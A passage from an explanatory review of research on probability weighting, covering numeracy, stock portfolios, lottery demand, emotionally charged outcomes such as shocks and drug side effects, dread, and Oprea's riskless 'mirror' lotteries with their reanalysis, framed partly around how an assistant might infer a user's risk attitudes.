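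Chesney and colleagues then asked people for the probability that someone would steal something from them in the next year, that nobody would, and that someone would break in and steal something. They repeated the questions for the next five years. To be consistent, the chances of a theft and of no theft should add up to 100%, for example, and a burglary can't be more likely than a theft of any kind. By one scoring method, 33% of the estimators' judgments were inconsistent, compared with 42% for the others (p = 0.07). A second method gave a clearer difference (p = 0.02), but the averages printed for it in the article show the opposite of what the text describes.

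The experiment by Chesney and colleagues provides some evidence that numeracy affects how people form beliefs about risk. It bears only indirectly on the inverse-S curve, because no participants priced a series of gambles with stated odds. Participants did rate the attractiveness of bets, but their ratings didn't show the expected link with numeracy, so the researchers couldn't use that task to test the training.

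They also raise the possibility that practice with numbers put people in the mood to use skills they already had. A trained person might lower her price for a 5% chance of $100 from $13 to $5 because she now understood how rare a 5% event is, or because a week of sums had led her to treat the price as another sum. Her new price would show what she wants in the first case, but might hide it in the second.

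### Copying the most numerate person

If numerate people price gambles with a straighter curve, an assistant could estimate how prices change with numeracy and adjust a less numerate user's prices to match the top scorers'. The adjusted prices would show how that user would price gambles with a proper grasp of the odds only if people at every level of numeracy have the same underlying attitudes to risk.

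There are reasons to doubt that they do. Traczyk and colleagues cite evidence that numerate people tend to be wealthier, and someone with little money has a good reason to take a sure $3,000. A researcher who measures utility separately can allow for this. Numeracy may also protect people from being swayed by emotion, so a straighter curve could partly reflect weaker feelings about the prize. Economists who study household portfolios control for numeracy, but this removes any real differences in attitude associated with numeracy as well as the misperception.

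There is little direct evidence about values. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* describes a study of 409 people in which those who cared more about power showed a smaller certainty effect. But the full statistical model explained only 2% of the differences between people and wasn't significant. Objective numeracy mattered only slightly, and only in combination with how much people enjoyed thinking. So the study gives little reason to think values explain the link with numeracy, and it also casts doubt on how general that link is.

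A habit of computing averages is a more definite problem. Traczyk and colleagues asked people how good they were with numbers and how much they liked using them. Those who rated themselves highly more often chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, even when the difference was small (a correlation of 0.20). People with high test scores did not show this pattern. Someone with this habit may say a 5% chance of $100 is worth $5 because she multiplied the two numbers, though she would happily have paid $8 for the thrill. She might defend her answer as a sensible policy, or admit that she never asked herself what the ticket was worth to her. Either way, her price is a poor guide to what someone who doesn't multiply wants.

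A straight average curve among numerate people wouldn't show that they were all neutral about risk, because some might overweight small probabilities, others might be as cautious as Buchak's example, and these differences could cancel out in the average. An assistant that used this average to correct a less numerate user would replace her attitude with one that perhaps none of the numerate people hold.

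## Lottery tickets and stock portfolios

Two groups of economists have tried to account for poor understanding when studying decisions people make with their own money. One group measured Americans' probability weighting with small gambles and compared it with the shares they owned. The other estimated how much less Americans would spend on lottery tickets if everyone did as well as the top scorers in a survey. Both groups measured people's understanding directly, which the deductible test doesn't do, and both attributed what poor understanding didn't explain mostly to preference.

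### Gambles and share portfolios

Someone who gives extra weight to small chances of a big win should like owning shares in one or two companies. Few companies multiply in value, but a person who owns only one might hold one of those few, whereas a fund that holds the whole market averages their gains with the returns of every other company. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction on a representative sample of Americans in *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*.

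In the summer of 2017, 2,671 members of an online panel answered six questions about gambles that paid $42 with a stated probability and $6 otherwise. Each question started with a sure amount close to the gamble's average payoff, and the computer adjusted it over three rounds to approximate the person's certainty equivalent. The participants knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would count for real money. On average they answered as follows (the last column assumes linear utility):

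| Chance of $42 | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Shortfall from average payoff | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.80 | $8.40 | −7.1% | 7% |
| 12% | $10.32 | $10.60 | −2.3% | 13% |
| 25% | $15.00 | $14.30 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 50% | $24.00 | $20.40 | 15.1% | 40% |
| 75% | $33.00 | $25.50 | 22.8% | 54% |
| 88% | $37.68 | $27.00 | 28.2% | 58% |

The curve has the usual shape, but these Americans overweighted a 5% chance much less than Tversky and Kahneman's students did. Most of the bend is at high probabilities, where raising the chance from 75% to 88% added only four points to the weight.

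Dimmock and colleagues scored each person by adding up the shortfalls at 50%, 75% and 88% and subtracting those at 5%, 12% and 25%. The average score was 0.71, and 81% of people scored above zero. Buchak's cautious person would score about −0.36, so the measure distinguishes steady caution from an inverse-S curve. However, someone to whom all six chances felt much alike would score high, and so would someone who liked long shots on reflection.

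Of the participants, 741 owned shares or share funds outside their retirement accounts. On average they kept 45% of this money in individual companies, and half of those who owned individual shares held only one or two. After allowing for income, wealth, education and other traits, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with keeping another 12.7 percentage points of the money in individual companies and with losing 4.3% of the market's return per unit of risk. Dimmock and colleagues estimate that this costs the average stockholder $2,504 a year and the median one $351.

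High scorers also picked shares that looked more like lottery tickets, with daily returns more skewed towards rare large gains. They didn't favour shares that rose and fell more with the market, which people who simply loved risk might have picked. They were also more likely than low scorers to own no shares at all rather than only funds, which doesn't fit a love of risk or general optimism.

The relationship is fairly weak. The 95% interval around the 12.7-point estimate runs from about 3 to 23 points, and the score alone explained only about 1% of the differences in how people divided their money.

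### Taste or poor understanding?

Dimmock and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2018 working paper that these choices "reflect preferences rather than probability unsophistication or limited financial knowledge". They dropped the sentence from the 2019 abstract but kept the conclusion in the text. They say that teaching people about probability or financial markets would not change these preferences, so they mean something close to endorsed risk weighting.

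Their main evidence is that the link between weighting and portfolios survives among people who understand more:

| Shareholders included | Extra share in individual companies per standard deviation of score |
|---|---|
| All 741 | 12.7 points |
| 584 with a college degree | 11.6 points |
| 567 with full marks on numeracy | 9.2 points |
| 577 with full marks on financial literacy | 14.8 points |
| 634 who knew a share fund is usually safer than one company's shares | 11.4 points |

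The last row is good evidence against one alternative, that high scorers buy single shares because nobody has told them about the risk. The numeracy row is less convincing. The test had only three questions and about three-quarters of shareholders got them all right, so full marks don't guarantee a good sense of how rare a 5% event is. That row's estimate is also the smallest of the five and isn't significant at the 5% level.

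Dimmock and colleagues also found that people with better numeracy had slightly higher inverse-S scores (a correlation of 0.11). This suggests that poor understanding doesn't cause the curve, and it conflicts with the laboratory studies of pricing. But guessing could hide a negative correlation between numeracy and inverse-S scores. Because each question started near the gamble's average payoff, a person who chose at random would tend to score close to zero. After each question, the researchers added a choice with only one answer consistent with the person's earlier ones. People got it wrong about 27% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from pure guessing. If less numerate people guessed more often, their scores would be low even though they understood the odds poorly.

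Limited financial knowledge evidently matters for portfolios in its own right. Among people with the same inverse-S score, each additional correct answer to a financial literacy question was associated with 22 points less invested in individual companies.

Unlike the gambles, shares don't come with stated odds, and Dimmock and colleagues had no data on what people expected their shares to do. They also didn't teach any of these investors about probability to see whether they would sell. Their checks make ignorance of diversification an unlikely explanation for the link, but don't rule out probability insensitivity.

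### Lottery tickets

Americans spent $87 billion on state lotteries in 2019, or $679 per household, and Knowledge at Wharton reports that they now spend more than $100 billion a year. State lotteries return about 60% of sales as prizes. The two big multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball, return only about 30%, and a ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is about 1 in 300 million.

In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (2025), Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues first estimated how much weight buyers give the chance of winning the jackpot. When nobody wins, the jackpot rolls over to the next draw, so luck makes some jackpots larger than others. A one-dollar rise in the jackpot's average value per ticket increased sales over three times as much as a one-dollar price cut would. People who weighted the jackpot by its true probability would respond less to the jackpot than to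 the price, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has won millions. In the 2023 version of the paper, they estimated that buyers give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability warrants, as if the chance of winning were about 1 in 1.4 million.

Sales didn't respond detectably to the second prize, although its odds of 1 in 12 million are also tiny. The 1992 curve and other standard curves can't reproduce this, because they overweight every small chance. Perhaps people pay to daydream about the jackpot in particular, or perhaps they notice only the largest number on the billboard, but we can't tell which from sales figures.

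The researchers therefore surveyed a nationally representative panel about lottery spending and several possible sources of error. They measured financial literacy, perceived self-control, and beliefs about what share of takings lotteries pay back. They also tested for mistakes in statistical reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy (thinking that a number is "due" because it hasn't come up lately) and trouble working out an average payoff. People who did worse on these measures spent more on tickets, even among people with similar backgrounds, risk aversion and enjoyment of playing.

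The average person thought that lotteries return only 29% of their takings, about half the true figure, and this common error probably reduces spending on tickets. Overestimating the average return is therefore unlikely to explain why these people buy tickets, though someone who estimates it correctly might still feel that winning the jackpot is more likely than it is.

Lockwood and colleagues then used the regression to predict what people would spend if they had perfect self-control, correct beliefs about returns, and the financial literacy and statistical skill of the highest scorers. They predicted that people would spend 43% less, which would lower the average household's spending from $679 to about $387 a year. In the published abstract, they attribute the remaining demand to other factors, such as entertainment or the pleasure of looking forward to a possible win.

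Bias explains a smaller share of the weight buyers give the jackpot than of their spending. In the 2023 version, it accounts on average for 30% of the gap between that weight and the true probability, ranging from 17% for better-off occasional players to 33% for high-income heavy spenders. With the average bias removed, buyers would still give the jackpot about 155 times the weight its probability warrants. Calling the remainder a preference means accepting that people would stand by a weight that large.

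### What the other $60 shows

Suppose a household spends $100 a year on lottery tickets and scores four points below the top on a test of statistical reasoning. If, in a regression, each extra point goes with $10 less spending, the household's predicted spending without bias is 100 − 4 × 10, or $60.

This shows that otherwise similar households with top scores spend about $60, but not that this household would cut its spending to $60 if someone taught it statistics. Lockwood and colleagues say that their predictions are not the causal effects of bias, and in an earlier abstract they used the more careful phrase "statistically account for".

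The household's spending without bias could be well above or below $60:

| What the regression gets wrong | Spending without bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 |
| Test scores are partly luck | $50 |
| Another bias, which the survey missed, adds $20 | $40 |
| Half of the $40 difference comes from a harmless trait that low scorers share | $80 |

The $50 assumes that the household has an average score and that only 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill. The rest is luck on the day, which makes the measured slope of $10 a point too small. The true slope is $10/0.8, or $12.50 a point, so the household's four points correspond to $50. Lockwood and colleagues corrected for this kind of error by questioning the same people again a year later. The correction doesn't help if people misread a question the same way both times, or if the test leaves out the skill that matters.

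Comparing top scorers with everyone else won't reveal a false idea of how happy a jackpot would make them if top scorers have it too, as they may. The same goes for any misperception that nearly everybody shares. Very few people can have much feeling for the difference between 1 in 300 million and 1 in 1.4 million, however well they do on a test. If top scorers also lack that feeling, the effect on their spending is included in the $60 and mistaken for preference. Dimmock and colleagues' check on highly numerate shareholders has the same weakness.

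The $80 is possible because people who score poorly on statistics differ from top scorers in other ways. They may work with people who buy tickets together every week, or have fewer other affordable treats. Lockwood and colleagues asked how much people enjoy playing to allow for some of this. But a few survey questions can't measure enjoyment perfectly, and if low scorers enjoy the lottery more than their answers show, the regression will count spending that comes from enjoyment as an effect of their lack of skill.

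These errors can also occur together. The prediction is also an average over many households, and without bias some of them would spend nothing and others the full $100. An assistant that manages this household's budget could treat the $60 as a reason to explain the odds, but it shouldn't treat that figure as a spending limit.

### Taxing a preference or a mistake

A state that runs a lottery has to set its own cut, which works like a tax on tickets. Lockwood and colleagues derive a formula for the best markup, meaning the price of a ticket minus what it costs the state to supply, prizes included:

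markup = γ(1 + σ) − c/|ζ|

Here γ is how much bias inflates the value that buyers who would respond to a price change place on a ticket. The term σ is positive if correcting the bias mostly helps people on low incomes. The last part allows for the burden on poorer buyers. In it, c measures how concentrated purchases are among the people for whom the government values an extra dollar most, and ζ is the proportional change in sales when the price rises by a dollar, about −0.5 in their data.

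Suppose bias inflates the value of a ticket by 50 cents, σ is 0.1 and c is 0.05. The best markup is then 0.55 − 0.10, or 45 cents. If the same purchases reflect a preference, γ is zero and the best markup is −10 cents, so the state should sell tickets for less than they cost. This would subsidise something poorer people like, and in the model the state can raise money through income tax.

Using the biases they estimated, Lockwood and colleagues find that the best tax is slightly lower than the present one, which takes roughly 60 cents of each dollar spent on the two big games. They find that those games benefit the country overall, mainly by raising public money, although they may harm heavy spenders. If there were no bias, heavy spenders on low incomes would gain the most. If bias were more than about twice the estimate, lotteries would do more harm than good. The true bias would be at that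 threshold if a survey caught only half of people's biases.

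## Outcomes that arouse strong feeling

Lottery jackpots and medical risks arouse hope and fear, but most of the experiments described so far used sums of money too small to arouse much of either. If feelings change how people weight probabilities, an assistant that learned a person's weighting curve from small gambles could badly misjudge how she wants to handle the risk of a drug's side effects.

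In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argue that emotion helps shape the probability-weighting curve, which psychologists usually explain by diminishing sensitivity, as Tversky and Kahneman did. An affect-rich outcome, one that arouses strong feeling, gives people something to hope for or fear as soon as it becomes possible, and the feeling changes little as the odds rise. They should therefore react strongly when such an outcome goes from impossible to possible or from likely to certain, but hardly at all to changes in between.

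### A kiss and an electric shock

In one experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% chose the money, but when the choice was between a 1% chance of each, 65% chose the kiss.

Expected utility theory and prospect theory both rule out this reversal, because both give two equally likely prizes the same weight. The reversal therefore suggests that a 1% chance of a kiss gets more weight than a 1% chance of $50.

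In another study, students imagined a risk of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were:

| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Rottenstreich and Hsee chose sums of money that matched what people in a pilot study would pay for the affect-rich outcomes. If a shock that is sure to happen is as bad as losing $20, the students gave a weight of 35% to a 1% chance of a shock and 50% to a 99% chance. For money, the weights were 5% and 90%. In Gonzalez and Wu's terms, γ is only about 0.07 for the shock and about 0.56 for money, which is almost the same as for the person who pays $13 and $79.

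The kiss result did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study as one of 28 preregistered replications. The project recruited 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, and gave each experiment to about half of its 125 samples. In the original study, moving from certainty to a 1% chance multiplied the odds of choosing the kiss by more than four. In the replication, it multiplied them by 0.87, according to *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. At that ratio, if half of people choose a certain kiss, about 47% would choose a 1% chance of one. The effect is tiny but statistically significant, and in the opposite direction to the original.

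This is strong evidence against the kiss reversal, but it doesn't test the shock prices. Some people may also feel little about a kiss from a film star, and the theory makes no prediction for them.

Evidence from real shocks is also unfavourable to the theory. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) had people choose between gambles whose outcomes were electric shocks. They fitted Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve and got parameters similar to those from earlier studies of monetary losses. The common ratio effect was also widespread. The curve for shocks was therefore bent, but apparently no more than the curve for money, although a comparison between different studies could miss a moderate difference. In *Money does not stink*, however, people handled probabilities differently when they gambled with unpleasant odours than when they gambled with money.

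### Outcomes without a number

A shock also differs from a $20 loss in that it has no numeric value. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) argues that people can easily combine a sum of money with a probability to get at least a rough expected value, but that this is harder with most other outcomes because they aren't numeric. A person can take 1% of $20, but it is unclear what 1% of a shock would be. On this account, people would neglect the odds for a dull object as readily as for a frightening one.

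One of their experiments supports this. When people first put a price on an item, they responded to its probability as much as they did when the outcome was money. The items were ordinary consumer goods, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether setting a price would also help with outcomes people dread.

### Matching side effects to money

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) compared each person's choices about affect-rich outcomes with the same person's choices about money. Students at the University of Basel imagined taking a drug for an illness and said how much extra they would pay for a version without a given side effect, such as fever, insomnia or memory loss. They later chose between drugs that carried a risk of these side effects, and between gambles in which they could lose the sums they had named.

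Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15% chance of causing fever and drug B a 10% chance of causing insomnia. At her own prices, the average losses are 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so someone who follows expected value takes B. Someone who ignores the odds and avoids the worse outcome takes A. Psychologists call this second rule minimax. Its counterpart for gains, maximax, picks the option with the better prize. The researchers worked out which rule best fitted each student's 13 choices of each kind:

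| Outcomes | Pairs in which students reversed their choice | Followed expected value (money, then affect-rich) | Ignored probability (money, then affect-rich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (40 students) | 46% | 60%, 30% | 5%, 45% |
| Hotel amenities (80 students) | 37% | 94%, 59% | 4%, 39% |
| Side effects (96 students) | 43% | 73%, 20% | 21%, 76% |

The students rated the side effects as more upsetting than losing the sums they had named, and nearly all the hotel amenities as more pleasing than winning the equivalent money. If their prices had simply been unreliable, more of them should have appeared to guess in the affect-rich choices. But the share who fitted neither rule hardly rose in the hotel study and fell slightly in the others.

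In the third study, students clicked on boxes to reveal the odds and outcomes. For money, they clicked on probabilities and outcomes equally often, about 5.5 times each per problem. For drugs, they clicked on probabilities 4.0 times and outcomes 4.5 times, so they showed less interest in the odds but did not ignore them. Each problem had four probability boxes, so even for drugs the average student clicked often enough to open all of them once. Many must have seen the odds and then made little use of them.

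### A flat curve or no curve

A student who picks the milder side effect whatever the odds could be following minimax. She could also be weighting probabilities by a very flat curve, as Rottenstreich and Hsee propose. Pachur and colleagues tried to tell the two explanations apart by fitting prospect theory, with Gonzalez and Wu's curve, to all the students' choices together. For the side effects, the curve's γ parameter fell to 0.001, apparently the lowest value that helped the fit, and prospect theory and minimax did equally well.

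The tie was almost inevitable, because a completely flat curve leads to the same choices as a rule that ignores probability. When γ is zero, the curve gives every probability between 0 and 1 the same weight, δ/(1 + δ). That weight cancels out of any comparison between two drugs, so only the side effects matter.

Pachur and colleagues also describe the two kinds of model as fitting about equally well for hotel amenities, but their figures show prospect theory fitting better. Its score on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each adjustable parameter, was 1,247 against 1,310 for maximax. Lower is better, and a gap of 63 points is very large. The curve for amenities was also no flatter than the one for money, with a γ of 0.62 against 0.60, but it was much higher, with a δ of 7.3 against 2.2. For these pleasant outcomes, feeling seems to have made every chance more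 attractive without making people less sensitive to the odds.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, designed gambles that could distinguish people who weight probabilities along a flattened curve from people who ignore them. They gave 82 students 44 pairs of drugs and 44 matching pairs of monetary losses, with probabilities from 0.3% to 98%. Even a strongly bent inverse-S curve is steep near 0% and 100%, so a person who weights probabilities at all should respond to differences there.

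A student might value avoiding fever at 15 francs and avoiding diarrhoea at 20. One drug has a 50% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 1% chance of causing diarrhoea. With a γ of 0.34 and a δ of 1, she gives the 50% chance a weight of 50% and the 1% chance a weight of 17%. The fever then counts for 7.50 francs and the diarrhoea for about 3.50, so she chooses the drug that could cause diarrhoea. A student with the same values who follows minimax chooses the other drug, because diarrhoea is the worse outcome.

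| Best description of the student | Monetary losses | Side effects | Side effects shown with the student's own prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 95% | 29% | 32.5% |
| Minimax | 0% | 31% | 22.5% |
| Neither beat random choice | 5% | 40% | 45% |

(The middle two columns describe 42 students and the last column the other 40, whose choices about money looked much the same.)

Some students apparently did ignore the odds when side effects were at stake, but the largest group fitted neither account. After the penalty for its four parameters, prospect theory scored about 59 on average for side effects, only slightly better than the 61 for random choice. For money, it scored about 40. The shares in the middle column therefore rest on much weaker evidence than those for money. Suter and colleagues acknowledge this in part by calling the evidence for the typical classification moderate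 to strong.

They suggest that unreliable prices may explain the unclassified students. The students priced each side effect only once, and their prices for a week of fatigue ranged from about 1 franc to 850. If a student's price for insomnia is wrong, a model that relies on it will mispredict her choices even if she weighs the odds carefully. But unreliable prices don't explain why so many students consistently chose the milder side effect.

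The last column of the table is evidence against part of McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's objection. The students who saw their own prices next to the side effects had a number for each outcome, yet they chose much as the others did. The lack of a number may explain why people neglect the odds when the outcomes are ordinary goods, but it doesn't seem to explain these choices.

Suter and colleagues also looked for the effect among outcomes of the same kind. The fitted γ was 0.23 for the more upsetting monetary losses and 0.42 for the less upsetting ones. The corresponding values for side effects were 0.22 and 0.29. The comparison for money has a weakness, because the more upsetting losses were also much larger (a median of 200 francs against 15), and people may treat probabilities differently when more is at stake, with or without strong feeling. A related brain-imaging study, *The Neural Basis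 of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, also found a more strongly curved weighting function for medical choices than for monetary ones.

### Dread as part of the outcome

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this pattern probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that strong emotion makes people less sensitive to probability because they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. He considers it less than fully rational to treat a 1% chance of something as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance.

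But a person who is told that she may receive a shock also has to live with the prospect until she knows whether it will happen. Dread is unpleasant in itself, and she may reasonably pay to avoid it. Suppose she would pay $3 to avoid the pain of a certain shock and $7 to avoid the dread, which she feels equally at any probability above zero. She understands the odds and weights the pain by its true probability, p. She will then pay

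7 + 3p

dollars to escape the risk, or $7.03 when the chance is 1% and $9.97 when it is 99%. These are almost exactly the median prices that Rottenstreich and Hsee found.

A researcher who overlooks the dread will divide each price by the $10 she would pay to avoid a certain shock, and will take the results for probability weights. The table compares them with the weights implied by the average parameters that Suter and colleagues estimated for students who weren't shown their prices:

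| True chance | Apparent weight in the dread example | Students' weight, side effects | Students' weight, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 54% | 15% |
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 63% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 96% | 94% |

The curve for side effects looks more like the dread example than like the curve for money. This is only suggestive, since prospect theory best described fewer than a third of these students. But Rottenstreich and Shu predicted this kind of change in 2004, when they proposed that dread and savouring would raise the value people place on affect-rich gambles at every probability.

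A fixed amount of dread does not explain everything. If people would pay $20 to avoid a certain shock, as the matching in the 2001 study implies, they should pay nearly as much to avoid a 99% chance of one. The students offered only $10. Dreading a shock that will probably never come is easier to defend than getting $10 worth of hope from a 1% chance of escape.

Feelings could also explain the choices of the person who pays $13 for a 5% chance of $100 and $79 for a 95% chance. She may value the long shot at $5 plus $8 for the pleasure of hoping, and the near-certain prize at $95 less $16 for the worry of missing out. In the earlier notation, her perception s and her attitude r would both be straight. The bend would come from how she values the outcomes, including her feelings while she waits.

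Choices alone can't distinguish someone who registers the odds and counts dread as a harm from someone who neglects the odds. Suter and colleagues fitted a model, proposed by Mukherjee in 2010, that sums two parts, one that ignores probability and one that weights outcomes by their true probabilities. The part that ignores probability had a weight of 0.44 for side effects and 0.20 for money. Mukherjee attributes this part to an emotional system that doesn't register the odds. For gambles with one possible bad outcome, however, the formula has the same form as the dread example, so the same estimate could describe someone who registers the odds and counts dread as a harm. The model didn't describe individual students better than prospect theory and minimax did, which is mild evidence against both interpretations.

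Sunstein gives an example of dread without a mistaken belief. About a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, he took a flight that he believed was very unlikely to be dangerous, and he was miserable the night before. He also notes that people may refuse to travel because they expect to be afraid, even if they think on reflection that the fear is not entirely rational. Such a person might well endorse staying at home, given that she will feel the fear, even though she wouldn't endorse the fear itself.

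### How to separate the readings

Measurements of fear can show whether dread depends on the odds. Pachur and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Elliott in which people waiting for a shock had the same heart rate whether its probability was 50% or 100%. This fits the assumption that dread adds a fixed disutility, at least for high probabilities. It also fits probability neglect, because a person who ignores the odds would be equally frightened in both cases.

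A better test would vary how long people wait for the draw that decides whether they get a shock, because dread takes time to feel. Suppose a person will pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock when the draw is next week. If she will pay only a few cents when the draw takes place at once, most of the $7 was to avoid the dread of waiting. If she will pay $7 in both cases, dread during the wait can't explain the amount. A researcher would have to keep the date of the shock itself the same, since people may also care about when pain happens.

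An experimenter could also vary whether a participant knows about the risk while it lasts. Suppose she sets a price today for removing a 1% risk of a shock from one of many later sessions, and won't be told which session it is. If she wants to avoid dread during that session, she should pay less than she would if she were going to be told. If she neglects the odds whenever she thinks about a shock, keeping the session secret should make little difference to her price.

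Fear that has nothing to do with the gamble can also help separate attitude to risk from misperceived probability. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) give emotion its own role in decisions, unlike theories in which people only assess consequences and their likelihood. Traczyk and Fulawka (2016) showed people frightening or neutral pictures before a series of insurance decisions. The frightening pictures made the probability weighting curve bend more, but only among less numerate people. Buying insurance wouldn't remove fear caused by the pictures, so that fear is hard to count as a consequence people were paying to avoid. It seems instead to have interfered with how the less numerate people used the odds.

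Numeracy may also matter for feelings about the outcome itself. In *Feeling the numbers*, Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) studied how numeracy and these feelings combine, starting from evidence that people respond less to the odds of winning a $100 voucher when it is for a romantic dinner than when it is for an electricity bill. If numerate people still paid heavily to avoid a small chance of a dreaded outcome, a poor grasp of numbers would be a less likely explanation, but they might still not have considered how much avoiding the dread was worth to them.

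The right help depends on which reading is correct. Pachur and colleagues point out that if people overweight small chances of dreaded outcomes, it might help to draw their attention away from those chances. If people ignore probability, a doctor should make the odds more prominent, for instance with a picture of 100 patients in which one is coloured. If a patient still feels dread after understanding the picture, the assistant should treat that dread as a real harm, though sometimes it can be removed without a safer drug. She might prefer $7 worth of reassurance or a quicker test result.

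The assistant also has to consider what she will know. If she pays $13 for a long shot because she enjoys hoping for the prize, a ticket it buys without telling her is worth only $5 to her.

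## Riskless copies of lotteries

Hope, dread and attitudes to risk all depend on not knowing what will happen. An experimenter could remove all three by taking the uncertainty out of a gamble and leaving everything else the same. If the prices people put on it still followed the inverse-S curve, something else would have to be causing the curve.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, made riskless copies of lotteries using boxes. A subject sees 100 boxes, of which 10 contain $25 each and 90 are empty. In the lottery, the computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside, so the subject has a 10% chance of $25. In the lottery's deterministic mirror, the computer pays the total in all 100 boxes divided by 100, so the subject gets 10% of $25, or $2.50, for sure.

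A mirror has one correct price, even though people can reasonably disagree about the price of the lottery it copies. The mirror of a 5% chance of $100 pays the total in 100 boxes divided by 100. Five of the boxes hold $100 each, so it pays $5. If the person who pays $13 for the lottery also pays $13 for its mirror, a taste for long shots can't explain her choice, because the mirror involves no risk.

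### Prices with and without risk

Oprea ran the main version online in April 2023 with 184 people. Each person priced 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, and the order of the two sets was random. Eight lotteries test for the fourfold pattern, with a 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% chance of winning or losing $25. Two more have a 50% chance, and the last two mix a gain with a loss to measure loss aversion. For most tasks, the subject went down a list of sure amounts that rose by $1 a row and marked where she began to prefer the sure amount. One person in five received the outcome of one of her choices on top of a $6 fee.

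Both the lotteries and the mirrors produced the usual fourfold pattern. Averaged over the eight tasks, it was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 80% as strong, although nobody who priced the mirrors correctly could lose anything. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's lottery price and her mirror price was zero.

The same people tended to go wrong in both tasks. The strength of a person's pattern in mirrors correlated at 0.62 with its strength in lotteries. Oprea also sorted people by whether their prices were off by at least one row of the list, on average, in the direction prospect theory predicts. A pure attitude to risk should produce the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of people fitted that description. Another 59% showed the pattern in mirrors at least as strongly as in lotteries, and 22% showed it in both but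 more strongly in lotteries.

Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause. Oprea repeated the experiment with four boxes instead of 100, so that a 75% chance became three full boxes and one empty one, and the results hardly changed. He suspects that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and rely on a rough impression. In another version, asking people for a price directly instead of giving them a list changed prices about four times as much as removing the risk did.

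Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from complexity, by which he means the effort or difficulty of working out what something described in pieces is worth. He thinks the pattern tells us little about people's tastes for risk, so economists shouldn't allow for it when they judge welfare or design policy. He argues that the prices people give for lotteries are unlikely to reveal their attitude to risk, though he doesn't claim they have none.

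The earlier notation shows what this conclusion needs. Let m(p) be the weight a person gives to a share p of the boxes in a mirror. If the same error also distorts her view of a lottery before her attitude to risk comes into play, her weights for lotteries are

w(p) = r(m(p))

In the main run, the average curves for w and m were nearly the same, which makes r nearly a straight line. The average subject would then be risk-neutral after correcting her error, as expected utility theory predicts when only $25 is at stake. This conclusion holds only if subjects make the same error in lotteries as in mirrors.

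### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu posted a reanalysis of Oprea's data in February 2025, two months after the article appeared in the *American Economic Review*. They argue that the experiment confused most participants. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada.

Before pricing anything, subjects answered four questions about 100 boxes, half of them containing $16 and half empty. They chose from 0%, 50% and 100% to say how likely they were to receive $16, $8, $4 and nothing. For the lottery, $16 and nothing each have a 50% chance, while for the mirror $8 is certain. Over the two sets of questions, 75% of them made at least one mistake, and subjects found the mirrors harder than the lotteries.

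The other 25% priced the two kinds of boxes differently. Their median price for mirrors was at or near the correct value in every task, while their median prices for lotteries followed prospect theory. Most of them also showed this pattern individually.

Banki and his co-authors then checked for violations of dominance, which are prices that make no sense under any theory, such as offering more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. Data Colada reports that 21% of Oprea's subjects committed them, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments, and the rate in the reanalysis is five to ten times the usual one. Even among people who had answered every question correctly, the rate was 12.4%, higher than the rate among all subjects in any of the earlier studies.

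If people misunderstood the mirrors, some may have given false prices because they thought a mirror was a lottery. Their prices for mirrors would then express their attitude to risk, and the comparison would show nothing about error in lotteries. Others may have stopped paying attention and chosen a row more or less at random.

Random choices produce an inverse-S curve without any help from psychology. Suppose that a fifth of the subjects pick at random from a list that runs from $0 to $25, and that everyone else prices the mirrors correctly. The random prices average $12.50, so the average price of the 10% mirror is

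0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

and the average price of the 90% mirror is $20.50. Divided by $25, these prices imply weights of 18% and 82%. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve gives 19% and 71%. A researcher who looked at averages would see a familiar bend, although no individual had one, whereas the median prices would be correct.

Careless subjects can also create a correlation. Suppose the attentive four-fifths like long shots, which shows in their lottery prices but not in their mirror prices, while the careless fifth make large errors in both. Across the group, people with a strong pattern in mirrors will also have a strong one in lotteries, even though most people's lottery prices reflect what they want.

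### Medians and lopsided errors

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the result survives if we drop everyone who made a mistake on the questions. It disappears only if we also switch from averages to medians. Among those who remained, average mirror prices still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks that test for the fourfold pattern and loss aversion (p < 0.001 in each). The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also stayed about as strong as before.

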